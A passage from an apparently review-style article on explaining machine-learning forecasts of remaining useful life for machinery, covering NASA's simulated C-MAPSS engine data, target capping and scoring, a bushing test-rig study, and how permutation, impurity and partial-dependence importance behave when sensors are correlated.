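# Explaining remaining-useful-life predictions for machinery with engineering knowledge: global and local views

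## Remaining useful life and the two kinds of explanation

Remaining useful life (RUL) is the time or number of operating cycles a machine or part will run before it fails. If one flight counts as one cycle, a jet engine that will reach its failure limit after 40 more flights has an RUL of 40 cycles. Prognostics, a branch of maintenance engineering, estimates RUL. Operators who replace parts on a fixed schedule throw away good ones, but waiting for a breakdown means paying for downtime and any damage the failing part causes. A good forecast lets the workshop act shortly before the failure.

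A part can fail in this sense while it still partly works, because in safety-critical work the end of life is often a preset margin, as Goebel, Saxena and colleagues (2011) point out in *Prognostic Performance Metrics*. They also stress that every forecast depends on future use, so the same engine may have 40 cycles left on easy routes and fewer on hard ones. Nobody can check the forecast until the machine has failed, which can take many years for some equipment, as Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023) note in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*.

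*Relation between prognostics predictor evaluation metrics and local interpretability SHAP values* (Baptista, Goebel and Henriques, 2022) describes three broad ways to estimate remaining useful life. In physical prognostics, engineers write equations for the damage, such as how fast a crack grows under load, and run them forward in time. This works well where the equations exist, but for most complex machines they exist only in part. In reliability-based prognostics, engineers fit a probability distribution, usually the Weibull, to the failure times of many similar units. They can then estimate the share of a fleet of pumps that should survive 10,000 hours, but they learn little about the state of any one pump. In data-driven prognostics, they train a model on sensor records to learn the relation between readings and remaining life. Many industrial systems combine the three.

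Data-driven models are mostly the ones that need explaining. An engineer can interpret each term in a crack-growth equation, but not the thousands of weights in a neural network. Researchers have developed methods that compute explanations of such models, and have tried to apply engineers' knowledge to the results. It is much harder to determine whether this combination is right, and how to check it, than to determine whether the forecasts are accurate.

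### The simulated engines

A data-driven model needs run-to-failure data, which are sensor records of units followed until they failed. Saxena (2010) explains in *Simulating Degradation Data for Prognostic Algorithm Development* that these data are scarce because machines that ran to failure often carried no instruments, while maintenance crews intervene before well-instrumented machines can fail. NASA responded by simulating failures. Its program C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation) models a large commercial turbofan engine, and researchers now also use the name for the datasets it produced.

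Saxena, Goebel and colleagues describe how they simulated engine wear in *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*. Each engine starts with a random amount of wear. The simulation then reduces the flow and efficiency of a component at an exponential rate, and a health index tracks the smallest of several operating margins, such as the distance from a compressor stall. The engine fails when the index reaches zero. Because the simulation determines which component is faulty, explanations are easier to check. But knowing the faulty component doesn't establish which sensors a good model should use, since one worn compressor affects many readings at once.

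The data come in four subsets, FD001 to FD004. The training engines run until they fail. Each test engine's record stops some time before failure, and the task is to predict how many cycles the engine had left.

| Subset | Training engines | Test engines | Operating conditions | Fault modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 100 | 100 | One (sea level) | One: high-pressure compressor |
| FD002 | 260 | 259 | Six | One: high-pressure compressor |
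| FD003 | 100 | 100 | One (sea level) | Two: high-pressure compressor and fan |
| FD004 | 249 | 248 | Six | Two: high-pressure compressor and fan |

Even the official description of the data needs some care. NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025) lists 26 columns and labels the last "sensor measurement 26", but there are only 21 sensors, because five columns hold the engine's number, the cycle count and three operational settings. The page also gives FD004 248 training and 249 test engines. *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets*, by Ramasso and Saxena, gives 249 training and 248 test engines, and the table follows it because Saxena helped to generate the data. Later papers also contain slips. For example, Baptista and colleagues describe the measurements as taken at cruise, although NASA puts FD001, the subset they use, at sea level.

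A more common confusion involves a fifth dataset, which NASA made for a 2008 competition at the Prognostics and Health Management (PHM) conference. It has six operating conditions, one fault mode and 218 training engines, and the organisers withheld the true remaining lives of its test engines. Ramasso and Saxena reviewed forty publications and found researchers comparing results across these five datasets as if they were one.

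Operating conditions, which are combinations of altitude, speed and throttle setting, matter for explanation as well as accuracy. A temperature sensor reads differently at 42,000 feet than on the ground, whether or not the engine is worn. On FD002 and FD004, a model may therefore rely on a sensor because it indicates wear or because it indicates altitude. In *Auditing Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS Remaining Useful Life Evaluation*, Gupta rescaled the readings separately within each condition, which lowered the typical forecast error by an average of 4.4 cycles on FD002 and 7.4 on FD004.

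### From sensor windows to a number of cycles

The usual model takes a window of sensor readings from the last 30 or so cycles and outputs one RUL estimate. On FD001, seven of the 21 sensors barely change, so most researchers drop them and keep 14. A 30-cycle window then contains 14 × 30 = 420 numbers. The label for each training window is the RUL at its final cycle. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the label, using all windows from all training engines. At test time the model sees only the last available window of each engine.

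*Hybrid quantum recurrent neural network for remaining useful life prediction* (2025) gives the example of engine 2 of FD001, which fails at cycle 287, so its true RUL at cycle 100 is 187. An engine that early in life shows little or no wear, and its sensor readings could not distinguish 187 remaining cycles from 160. Most researchers therefore cap the target RUL, usually at 125 cycles, and let it fall in a straight line to zero once the true RUL drops below the cap. For engine 2, the target stays at 125 until cycle 162 and then counts down.

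With 30-cycle windows, engine 2 yields 258 training examples, and 133 of them, just over half, have the same label, 125. A forecast near 125 therefore means that no wear is visible yet. An explanation of such a forecast describes why the model rates the engine as healthy, and a technician would be wrong to read it as the reason the engine has 125 cycles left.

The figure of 125 is a convention with little justification. *Hybrid quantum recurrent neural network* derives it from the shortest life among the training engines, which is 128 cycles. One of the winning entries in the 2008 competition used 130. *A stacked deep convolutional neural network to predict the remaining useful life* (2021) rejects the plateau, arguing that assuming engines are healthy early in life can bias the model. *CruiseBench* (2026), a benchmark built on the newer N-CMAPSS data with their complete flight records, sets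 a separate cap for each dataset.

The choice of cap can strongly affect a model's error. Gupta trained models with caps of 100, 125 and 150 and left the test labels uncapped. On FD002, the cap accounted for 55.9% of the variation in error between configurations, more than the type of network or any other factor in the audit. Some researchers cap the test labels too. *A Comparative Study between Bayesian and Frequentist Neural Networks* (2019) objects that this makes the test easier and the results look better than they are.

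### Why late forecasts cost more

An engine that fails before its forecast date is worse than one that goes to the workshop early. The 2008 competition built this into its score, and researchers still report it. Let $d$ be the forecast minus the true RUL, so that a negative $d$ means the model expected failure too soon. Each test engine then contributes

$$s(d) = \begin{cases} e^{-d/13} - 1 & \text{if } d < 0 \\ e^{d/10} - 1 & \text{if } d \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

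and the total is the sum over engines, with zero for a perfect set of forecasts. For an error of −10 cycles the contribution is $e^{10/13} - 1$, or about 1.16. For +10 cycles it is $e^{1} - 1$, about 1.72, roughly half as much again. The gap widens quickly: at 30 cycles the early error adds 9.1 and the late one 19.1, so a single engine forecast 30 cycles late weighs as much as eleven engines forecast 10 cycles late.

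A few badly predicted engines can therefore account for most of the total score. Baptista and colleagues compared three models on FD001 and found that a simple neural network had the smallest average error, 26.4 cycles against 29.7 for a recurrent network. But its PHM score was much worse, 12,077 against 829, because it tended to overestimate remaining life. Both scores varied widely between runs. The scoring rule also favors cautious forecasts. One of the winning teams in 2008 capped its forecasts to reduce the risk of predicting failure too late, so the capped target is partly an assumption about wear and partly a way to get a better score.

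### Who asks for an explanation, and of what

A global explanation describes what a model relies on across all its predictions, while a local explanation describes what produced one particular prediction. Both are often attributions, which are numbers that measure how much each input contributed.

A global explanation describes what a model relies on across its predictions, and certifiers need one. In aerospace, as Baptista and colleagues observe, an applicant must show the regulator that a system meets minimal safety criteria, and a sensible explanation for one engine cannot establish that for a fleet. Global explanations are also useful to engine designers, because they identify the factors that drive deterioration and so what to improve.

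A local explanation tells a technician why the model gives one engine 30 remaining cycles when its neighbour, with the same hours, gets 90. It names the readings that lowered the forecast, which suggests where to look first. Pashami and colleagues assign local explanations to operators, technicians and managers, who must weigh the forecast against factors such as spare parts and staff. The model's developer needs both kinds, a global explanation to catch a model that relies on altitude instead of wear, and a local one to find out why the forecast for one engine was off by 50 cycles.

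Global and local explanations can differ without either being wrong. Suppose a model trained on FD003 uses one sensor almost exclusively to recognise fan damage. That sensor might rank in the middle when importance is averaged over all engines, but determine the forecast for an engine with a failing fan. A technician with only the global ranking would look in the wrong place. Pashami and colleagues acknowledge that neither researchers nor practitioners agree yet on which explanations maintenance work needs.

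Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models, such as short decision trees, are readable by design, and an engineer can follow their rules from the readings to the forecast. For other models, researchers derive a post-hoc explanation from the model's behaviour after training. The two best-known tools, LIME and SHAP, do this. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and simpler than it, so the two may not match.

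### Faithful, plausible, or both

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model does, and plausible if it fits what an expert expects. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, warn that a heatmap may look mechanically sensible and still misdescribe the model. These heatmaps are grids that colour the sensors and cycles a forecast supposedly depended on. To check faithfulness, they blank out the readings with the highest attributions and see how far the forecast moves. If it hardly moves, the model was using something else. This test doesn't draw on an engineer's opinion, and it can't show that the model's reasons are good engineering.

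The reverse failure, an explanation that is probably faithful but of no practical use, appears in *Explainable, Interpretable & Trustworthy AI for Intelligent Digital Twin* (Kobayashi and Alam, 2024). For a demonstration, they trained four models on 80% of the 223 recorded cycles of a single engine from the 2008 competition data. The inputs included the cycle counter, and they computed the RUL as the engine's last cycle minus the current one, so the target was a constant minus the counter. The best model fitted the test cycles almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.9999), and the counter was the main influence in both the global rankings and the local LIME explanations. That is very likely true of these models, but it would be worthless for a second engine that lasted 150 cycles. An engineer would see the problem at once, because engines do not all wear out at the same rate as they age.

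What the engineer brings to such a judgement is domain knowledge, meaning what people know about the machine independently of the model. It comes in several kinds:

- Failure physics, the laws by which damage grows. The Coffin–Manson model of crack growth is an example, and Saxena cites it among the models whose common exponential shape guided the simulated engine wear.
- Expected sensor directions. Exhaust gas temperature moves towards its limit as an engine deteriorates, so a rising reading should shorten the forecast, and an attribution with the opposite sign calls for a reason.
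- Maintenance records. If vibration drops overnight, the log may show that a crew replaced a bearing, where the sensor record alone would suggest that the machine had healed.
- Technicians' experience. Different faults can produce similar symptoms, and someone who has opened the machine many times may be able to tell them apart before the workshop replaces a healthy part.

C-MAPSS can support only the first two. Its engines are simulated, so they have no maintenance logs and no technician has worked on them.

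## The bushing study and the case for bringing engineers in

Unlike C-MAPSS, a test rig has technicians to consult. *Interpreting Remaining Useful Life estimations* (Serradilla, Zugasti and colleagues, 2020) forecasts the remaining life of bushings on a test rig and explains the forecasts. A bushing is a sleeve that lines a hole, so that a shaft moving in the hole wears out the cheap sleeve instead of the housing. The researchers came from Mondragon University in the Basque Country and worked with Fagor Arrasate, which makes industrial presses, and Koniker, a research cooperative.

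### Fatigue tests on a rig

The rig runs fatigue tests, which load a bushing repeatedly to see how long it lasts. The tests are meant to find more suitable bushings, but they also produce run-to-failure data.

At each observation during a test, the model estimated the bushing's remaining life from the test settings and what the group calls environmental and operational conditions. Serradilla, Zugasti and Zurutuza (2020), in *Deep learning models for predictive maintenance*, define environmental conditions as outside influences, such as ambient temperature or vibration from the surroundings. Operational conditions are the specifications of the process, such as the desired speed, force or position. They treat sensor readings as a separate kind of data.

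Most C-MAPSS inputs are symptoms of wear. For example, a temperature rises because the compressor is worn. On the rig, many inputs are possible causes of wear, such as a high load. Attributing a prediction to a symptom helps a technician decide where to look, whereas attributing it to a setting could help a designer decide what to change.

If the settings stay fixed throughout a test, a model cannot use them to tell the first hour from the last, so it needs another input that changes as the test goes on. A rising temperature may reflect wear, but a count of elapsed cycles would mostly reveal the remaining life, as it did in Kobayashi and Alam's demonstration. Fixed settings also identify the test. If researchers split the observations at random, a model can memorise how long each test lasted and look accurate on the held-back observations from the same tests. The safe way to measure error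 in a study of this design is to hold back whole tests.

Serradilla and colleagues compared several regressors, which are models that output a number, and chose a random forest for its accuracy and its potential for explanation. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Nobody can follow hundreds of trees at once, so the forest still needs a post-hoc explanation. To explain individual forecasts and the model as a whole, the group used ELI5, a software library that can rank a model's inputs by importance, and LIME, which fits a simple model around one forecast.

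According to the study's abstract, domain knowledge and explanation together guided the creation, optimisation and interpretation of the model. On a rig like this one, a technician's contribution at each step might look as follows:

- Creation: the technician knows which settings the testers really vary and which conditions affect a bushing, and so which variables deserve a place among the inputs.
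- Optimisation: a first explanation may rank an input highly only because of the order in which the crew ran the tests. A technician who remembers that order can have the input removed before the next round of training.
- Interpretation: the technician compares the explanation with bushings that have come off the rig.

According to the abstract, the group gained knowledge of the process, validated what the experts knew, and concluded that understanding advanced models requires technicians to work with explanation techniques. The abstract gives no forecast error and names no influential variable. These are the judgements of the people who built the system, about one rig, so they are better read as a description of a way of working than as a measurement of its benefits.

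### From the rig to a production line

In *Adaptable and Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2021), Serradilla, Zugasti and colleagues looked for faults in the strokes of a production-line press but did not forecast RUL. Factories mostly record machines that work correctly, so the researchers trained an autoencoder on 516 normal strokes. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Because this one learned only from normal strokes, a large reconstruction error is a sign that a stroke is unusual.

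The researchers had no real failures to test on, so they altered normal recordings to imitate four faults. The alterations required engineering knowledge, such as how a misadjusted die affects the force signal. The detection score below has a maximum of 1.

| Fault imitated | Change to the signals | Autoencoder's detection score | Strokes that clustering left as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder input material | Forces 10% to 100% higher | 0.99 | 72% |
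| Misadjusted die | Press force arrives early | 0.99 | 72% |
| Degraded machine | Power use 10% to 100% higher for the same forces | 0.99 | 74% |
| Unbalanced loads | Input and output forces change places | 0.99 | 0% |

Detection worked well, even for the smallest changes. A simpler technique, the null-space method, scored 1.00 on most faults but only 0.47 when power use rose by 10%. Diagnosis was harder. The researchers grouped the faulty strokes by their compressed representations, hoping that each fault would form its own cluster, but only the unbalanced loads did so cleanly. Nearly three-quarters of the other strokes ended up in no cluster. For those, a technician would have to rely on the explanation, which traced the reconstruction error back to the input signals responsible. With artificial faults, the researchers know which signals they altered and can check whether the explanation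 identifies them. Real faults are messier and may disturb several signals at once.

The group then wrote down its way of working as a procedure. Serradilla, Zugasti and Zurutuza (2022), in *Methodology for data-driven predictive maintenance models design, development and implementation*, object that most research in the field tries to improve scores on simulated reference data and seldom addresses what industry requires. Their procedure divides a project into stages, steps and tasks, defines deliverables, and helps people in different roles collaborate, so that consulting experts does not depend on goodwill. They applied it to the bushing rig and the press. *Design and validation of a methodology to implement data-driven predictive maintenance* (2022), Serradilla's doctoral thesis, adds a third case, anomaly detection on simulated aircraft engines. Its stated motive is that data-driven systems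 rarely reach production because they fail to incorporate what domain experts know.

The team that designed the procedure also carried out all three applications. These applications show that people can follow the procedure, but not that it produces better models than a competent team would build without it. Testing that would require a second team to model the same machine using its own approach. According to the group's survey of deep learning, even machines of the same type behave differently because of mechanical tolerances, mounting and operating conditions, so an explanation that technicians approved for one press may need a new review on the next.

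### A model that is right for the wrong reason

Researchers give several reasons for combining explanation with expertise, and each needs its own evidence. The most common is that an accurate model may rely on a pattern that will not hold on the next machine. Jutte and Odyurt (2026), in *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that test accuracy cannot expose such a pattern if it appears in both the training and test data. Becker, Niemietz and Bergs (2025), in *Explainable neural network for time series-based condition monitoring in sheet metal shearing*, similarly criticize their own field for a focus on accuracy that left possible biases hidden.

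An attribution can show that a forecast depends on ambient temperature, but it takes an engineer who knows the test schedule to recognise that temperature tracked load only by accident, because the crew ran all the heavy-load tests in summer.

Jutte and Odyurt tried the approach on a small computer that was detecting objects in images. A neural network used windows of 100 readings of the computer's electric current to classify it as running normally, with a faulty fan or on too little voltage. It classified 83.78% of the test windows correctly. To explain the predictions, they split each signal into five components, including the local level of the current, its peaks and its rapid fluctuations, and computed a SHAP value for each. They had also tried a standard mathematical decomposition, but doubted that its components would mean much to an engineer.

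The local level had the most influence, and wrong answers coincided with drops in its SHAP value. A histogram showed that normal and faulty-fan runs often had similar current levels, which explained the errors. Jutte and Odyurt reasoned that a longer window would often contain more than one level and so be less ambiguous. Accuracy rose to 87.9% with 200 readings per window and 92.3% with 400.

This is good evidence that an explanation can lead a developer to a better model. But a developer who tried several window lengths would have found the same improvement, and the researchers diagnosed the problem and measured the gain on the same test data. The level was also a sensible thing for the network to rely on, and the network only lacked context, so this isn't a case of a model predicting for the wrong reason.

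An experimenter could test the argument by planting flaws in some models and asking engineers to review them all. If the argument holds, engineers who see explanations should reject more of the flawed models than engineers who see only test scores, without rejecting more of the sound ones. The flaws would have to be subtle. Kobayashi and Alam's cycle counter would be a poor choice, because an engineer could spot it in the list of inputs without any attributions.

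### Confirmation and discovery

The bushing study reports that the model validated expert knowledge and that the group learned something about the process. Both may be true. But if researchers count agreement with the experts as confirmation and disagreement as discovery, almost any explanation is a success. They need a way to tell a discovery from a mistake before they see the results.

A match between a model's explanation and engineers' expectations is informative only if the two could have differed. In the bushing study, domain knowledge helped to shape the model from the start, which makes some agreement likely. If technicians choose the ten inputs they consider important, the explanation cannot show that an eleventh matters more. In a stricter design, technicians would write down the expected ranking and the direction of each effect before anyone trained a model, and the inputs would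 include some that they consider irrelevant. Agreement would then be informative, particularly if the same ranking did not appear after researchers shuffled the lifetimes among the tests and retrained the model.

In *Anomaly Detection in Asset Degradation Process Using Variational Autoencoder and Explanations*, Jakubowski and colleagues (2021) describe another problem with the case for discovery, a mismatch between two ideas of cause. Engineers mean the mechanics of the real machine, but the model has only a correlation between input and output, which need not correspond to any cause. Becker and colleagues, who also want to recover insights hidden in models, respond to this problem by adapting a causal inference method to punch-force signals from fine blanking, a precision shearing process.

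If the testers on a bushing rig always raised load and speed together, a random forest might attribute to speed the damage that load had done. Its forecasts would be just as accurate as long as the two kept rising together. A technician may suspect the mistake, and the testers can check by running new tests at one load and several speeds to see whether the bushings' lives change as the model predicts. If they do, the group has learned something about bushings. Fatigue rigs suit this kind of discovery unusually well because testers can wear out parts on purpose to check an attribution, which an airline can't do with its engines.

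### The trust of the people who use the forecast

Many researchers give the more practical reason that people will ignore forecasts they do not trust. *Explainable and Interpretable AI-Assisted Remaining Useful Life Estimation for Aeroengines* (2022) calls explainability necessary for trusted predictions, especially for engines, where maintenance is expensive and safety standards are strict. The press study presents stakeholders' trust as a route to wider adoption. Cummins and colleagues (2024), in a survey also called *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, describe how Allah Bukhsh and colleagues applied LIME to a random forest, hoping to build trust among experts and decision makers. Goglio, Zarouchas and Arias Chao (2025), whose team includes a researcher at Swiss International Air Lines, propose building an airline's own knowledge, including its reliability data and operational context,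 into interpretable RUL models.

Few researchers have measured whether they achieve these aims. *Overview of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Prognostic and Health Management* (Nor, Pedapati and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 35 articles, selected from 3,048 records in five databases. It concluded that the human role and the metrics for judging explanations both needed more attention. It also found no sign that explanation harms performance, although this evidence was largely the results that each article reported for its own method. A post-hoc explanation cannot lower accuracy, because it leaves the model unchanged. Accuracy can fall when a team picks a simpler model because it is easier to read.

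The argument that explanation helps would be stronger if technicians who saw explanations accepted more of the correct forecasts and overruled more of the wrong ones. Greater trust is not enough, because a convincing explanation of a wrong forecast would also increase trust and could keep a failing engine in service.

In the Mondragon group's approach, technicians who helped choose the inputs may also trust the system because they helped build it, whatever the explanations look like. A study that compares technicians who took part with outsiders who had no explanations could not separate the effect of taking part from the effect of the explanations. It would need a third group of technicians who took part but saw no explanations.

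### What a certifier needs

In aviation, safety-critical systems need a regulator's approval as well as their users' trust. Baptista and colleagues quote Wilkinson and colleagues, of the US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA, who argue that nobody can judge a system's effect on software assurance without understanding the system's mechanisms. Software assurance is the work of showing that a program does what it should. Engineers can trace a requirement to the code that fulfils it in conventional software, but they can't trace one to particular weights in a neural network. Supporters of explanation hope that it can partly make up for this loss of traceability.

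To support a regulator's review of a model, a post-hoc explanation would have to be faithful across the machine's whole operating range, including conditions that are rare in the training data. It would also have to remain stable when the developer retrains the model, or each update would require a new review. An engineer could then judge whether the basis for the model's predictions makes physical sense, which error figures cannot show. The regulator would still have to accept that judgement as evidence.

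Baptista and colleagues also cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which they read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that affect them. That is a weak basis for demanding explanations in prognostics, because a forecast for a compressor is not a decision about a person. They add that prognostic technology is still immature and its developers have worked more on accuracy than on certification.

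How much evidence a certifier should require depends on how the operator uses the forecast. If the forecast can only bring a workshop visit forward, and the crew still carries out every scheduled inspection, an error mostly costs money. An airline that wants to skip an inspection because the model predicts another 80 cycles is relying on the model for safety, and needs much stronger evidence about how the model reached that prediction.

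## Global explanations of what a model relies on

Engineers usually compute global explanations with permutation importance, impurity importance or partial-dependence curves. All three can mislead when sensor readings rise and fall together, as they do on most machines.

### Shuffling one sensor

Permutation importance measures how much worse the forecasts get when one sensor's readings stop carrying information. Leo Breiman introduced it for random forests in 2001, but it works with any model:

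1. Run the model on engines that it did not train on and record the mean squared error.
2. Pick one sensor, say exhaust gas temperature, and deal its readings out again at random, so that each engine gets another engine's temperature. Leave all other readings in place.
3. Run the model again and record the new error.
4. Subtract the old error from the new one, and average the result over several shuffles.

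For $N$ examples, the importance of sensor $j$ is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\left(y_i - f(x_i^{\pi,j})\right)^2 - \left(y_i - f(x_i)\right)^2\right]$$

where $y_i$ is the true RUL, $f(x_i)$ is the forecast, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is the same set of readings with a shuffled value for sensor $j$. Suppose a model has a mean squared error of 225, a typical error of 15 cycles. If shuffling one sensor raises this to 1,025, a typical error of 32 cycles, the sensor's importance is 800.

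Global importance scores rank the sensors, and an engineer can compare this ranking with the sensors that ought to matter. The scores don't show whether a higher reading lengthens or shortens the predicted remaining life. A score of zero means that this model doesn't use the sensor, though another model might.

With run-to-failure data, the analyst should shuffle each sensor's 30-cycle window as a block. Shuffling a single cycle would change little, because the cycles on either side hold nearly the same value. Breiman tested each tree on the rows left out of its training sample, but here most of those rows have a near copy in the training data, because neighbouring windows from one engine share 29 of their 30 cycles. Testing on whole engines held out of training is safer.

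### The importance built into trees

Tree-based models come with a cheaper measure. A regression tree splits its training examples at thresholds, such as a temperature above or below some value, and training picks the splits that most reduce the spread of RUL within the resulting groups. If a split divides $n_v$ of the $n$ examples into a left group $L$ and a right group $R$, it reduces the variance by

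$$\Delta_v = \frac{n_v}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}_v - \frac{n_L}{n_v}\mathrm{Var}_L - \frac{n_R}{n_v}\mathrm{Var}_R\right]$$

A sensor's impurity importance is the sum of $\Delta_v$ over all the splits that use it, averaged over the trees. Suppose a tree's first split divides the examples into equal halves with average RULs of 100 and 40 cycles. The split reduces the variance by $30^2 = 900$, and this reduction counts toward the importance of the sensor it uses.

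The calculation needs no extra forecasts because training already produces every term. An engineer can also compare the thresholds of a single small tree with the limits in a maintenance manual, though a forest has too many thresholds to check this way. The weakness is that the credit comes from training data, where some splits only fit noise. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, note a bias towards inputs with more potential split points. A noisy sensor with thousands of distinct values has far more chances to produce a split that fits noise than an operating setting with six.

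In *Advancing aircraft engine RUL predictions*, Alomari, Andó and Baptista (2023) used model-derived importances to choose inputs for C-MAPSS. They averaged each input's importance over the models from several cross-validation rounds, then kept the highest-ranked inputs that together held about 70% of the total. This left five inputs on FD001, while four other selection methods kept ten to twelve. But the inputs were principal components, each a weighted mixture of statistics from many sensors, and all 15 candidates together captured only about half the variation in those statistics. An engineer has no expectation about a principal component such as "component 4", so the researchers used the mixture weights to relate the components back to the sensors.

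### Curves that show direction

A partial-dependence curve shows how the average forecast changes as one sensor varies. The analyst sets the sensor to the same value $v$ for every engine, leaves the other readings alone, averages the forecasts, and repeats this for a range of values:

$$PD_j(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i^{j=v})$$

An engineer can check whether the curve slopes in the expected direction and compare any sharp bend with the temperature at which crews start to worry. Flat stretches need caution in RUL work, since the 125-cycle cap alone may flatten the curve at low temperatures, even if early warming is harmful.

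An average curve can also hide opposite effects. Suppose a pressure falls as the compressor wears and rises as the fan wears, and a model has learned both patterns. The average curve could then be flat even though the pressure affects every forecast. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves draw one line per engine, so the two groups would appear as lines with opposite slopes.

### Two models that agree on every engine

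Correlated sensors complicate all of these calculations. Suppose a temperature $T$ and a pressure $P$, both standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, are equal on every engine. Model A forecasts $80 - 20T$ and model B forecasts $80 - 10T - 10P$. The two models then give the same forecast for every real engine, so no accuracy test on real engines could distinguish them.

Shuffling $T$ in model A replaces each engine's value with another engine's value $T'$, which shifts the forecast by $20(T - T')$. The average of $(T - T')^2$ is 2, the sum of two variances of 1. The squared error therefore rises by $400 \times 2 = 800$ on average if the model's existing errors are unrelated to $T$. Shuffling $P$ changes nothing because A does not use it. In model B, each sensor has a coefficient of 10, so shuffling either one raises the squared error by $100 \times 2 = 200$.

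| Calculation | Model A, $T$ | Model A, $P$ | Model B, $T$ | Model B, $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in squared error after shuffling the sensor | 800 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Slope of the partial-dependence curve | −20 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Rise in squared error after removing the sensor and retraining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who expected pressure to matter would be suspicious of A and satisfied with B, although the two models make identical forecasts for each engine. The explanations are faithful. A does ignore the pressure sensor, so a broken sensor would spoil B's forecasts but not A's. But the ranking doesn't show whether pressure is related to wear.

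The last row of the table instead shows the effect of retraining the model without a sensor. A model retrained without $T$ can use $P$ and perform just as well, and vice versa, so neither sensor matters by this measure, even though removing both would make the predictions much worse.

### Why machine sensors move together

Sensors on one machine are rarely independent because they share its operating conditions and wear. In *Using Federated Machine Learning in Predictive Maintenance of Jet Engines* (2025), heatmaps of FD001 show twelve sensors that correlate with almost all the others, apart from sensors 6, 9 and 14. FD001 has only one operating condition, so altitude cannot be the cause of these correlations.

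Physics and the control system also link sensor readings. *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships* (Chen and Li, 2026) gives the example of fuel flow and exhaust gas temperature. The control system sets the fuel flow according to the required thrust, and more fuel means more intense combustion and a hotter exhaust. The two readings move together because fuel flow drives exhaust temperature, not the reverse.

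Chen and Li also tested whether an algorithm could recover such a direction from the data. They took two FD001 readings, a fuel-flow ratio and the flow of air that cools the low-pressure turbine, and ran a causal discovery algorithm 200 times on random samples of the engines. It found a link in every run but never its direction, so the researchers had to supply that from engineering knowledge. More fuel puts a greater thermal load on the turbine, which calls for a change in cooling. Permutation importance does not show causal direction either, so a high rank for the cooling flow would not mean that cooling wears the engine out.

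### Forecasts for engines that cannot exist

Shuffling breaks these links. Suppose an engine has $T = P = 2$, so both models forecast 40 cycles. Shuffling might replace its pressure with another engine's value of −2. Model A still forecasts 40, but model B now forecasts 80. Nobody can say which forecast is right, because no engine can have those readings. On FD002, a shuffle could combine a sea-level temperature with the air pressure at 42,000 feet.

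The two models above are linear, so their behaviour in these impossible states is predictable. Flexible models are less predictable where they had no training data. Hooker and Mentch showed this with simulated data in which they knew the true importance of ten inputs. Five of the inputs had equal effects, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9. In random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above the other three, and often above an input whose true effect was 20% larger. In linear models, the inputs ranked in the correct order.

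In a simpler test, the output depended only on $x_1$, but a correlated input $x_2$ still seemed important in a random forest. The forest had learned the right pattern where it had data. Away from the data, its trees predicted averages of real examples along one edge or another, many of which had quite different outputs. More training data helped when the correlation was weak, but did not fully remove the error when it was strong.

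One remedy is to shuffle only among plausible values. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) first transform the data so that the new values stay within the observed range. They then predict each input from all the others and shuffle only the prediction errors. They also adapt accumulated local effects, a relative of partial dependence that changes a sensor's value in small steps, using only examples already near the value being examined.

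These methods keep the test points realistic, but the importance now measures what a sensor adds beyond the others. When $T$ exactly equals $P$, each sensor perfectly predicts the other, so nothing remains to shuffle and both importances are zero. If the correlation were 0.9, only 19% of the variance in $T$ would remain once $P$ was known, and under Hooker and Mentch's formula for linear models, the importance of $T$ in model B would drop from 200 to 38. This measure is useful to someone deciding which sensors to install, but a technician could misread a low value as a sign that temperature hardly matters. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field, also warns that conditional shuffling changes what the importance means.

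### Grouping sensors by component

Engineers often know which sensors belong together, and they can use this knowledge to shuffle a whole group at once. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2014), in *Grouped variable importance with random forests*, apply the same random shuffle to every member of a group, so the engine that receives another engine's temperature also receives its pressure. For a linear model, the importance of a group $J$ with coefficients $\alpha_J$ is

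$$I_J = 2\,\alpha_J^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_J)\,\alpha_J$$

For the pair $T$ and $P$, this gives 800 in both model A and model B, so the disagreement disappears. In model B, 800 is twice the sum of the two separate importances. Gregorutti and colleagues used grouping on flight data to find which parameters best predict long landings. They represented each parameter as a set of numbers describing its curve over the flight, and shuffled each set as a block.

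Grouping cannot show which sensor within a group the model uses. It also doesn't account for correlations between groups. For example, shuffling all the compressor's sensors on FD001 but not the turbine's can combine readings from a worn compressor with turbine readings from a new engine. Putting all twelve correlated sensors into one group would avoid this, but the ranking would then show little more than that those sensors matter.

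Compressor wear can also raise the temperature at the turbine outlet, so a high importance for the turbine group does not show that the turbine itself is faulty. Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, point out that the internal features of RUL models usually encode remaining life rather than the state of any particular component.

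*Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS* (Adeel, 2026) shows how much a grouped sensor ranking can change when forecast error barely does. Adeel trained gradient-boosted trees on FD004, once with raw sensor readings and once with readings rescaled within each operating condition. For each sensor, he combined the SHAP values, averaged over engines, of its current value, recent average, spread and change. The typical forecast error was 30.4 cycles with raw readings and 29.1 with rescaled ones.

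| Input on FD004 | Average contribution, raw readings (cycles) | Average contribution, rescaled readings (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle counter | 15.0 | 6.2 |
| Sensor 13, corrected fan speed | 10.6 | 1.8 |
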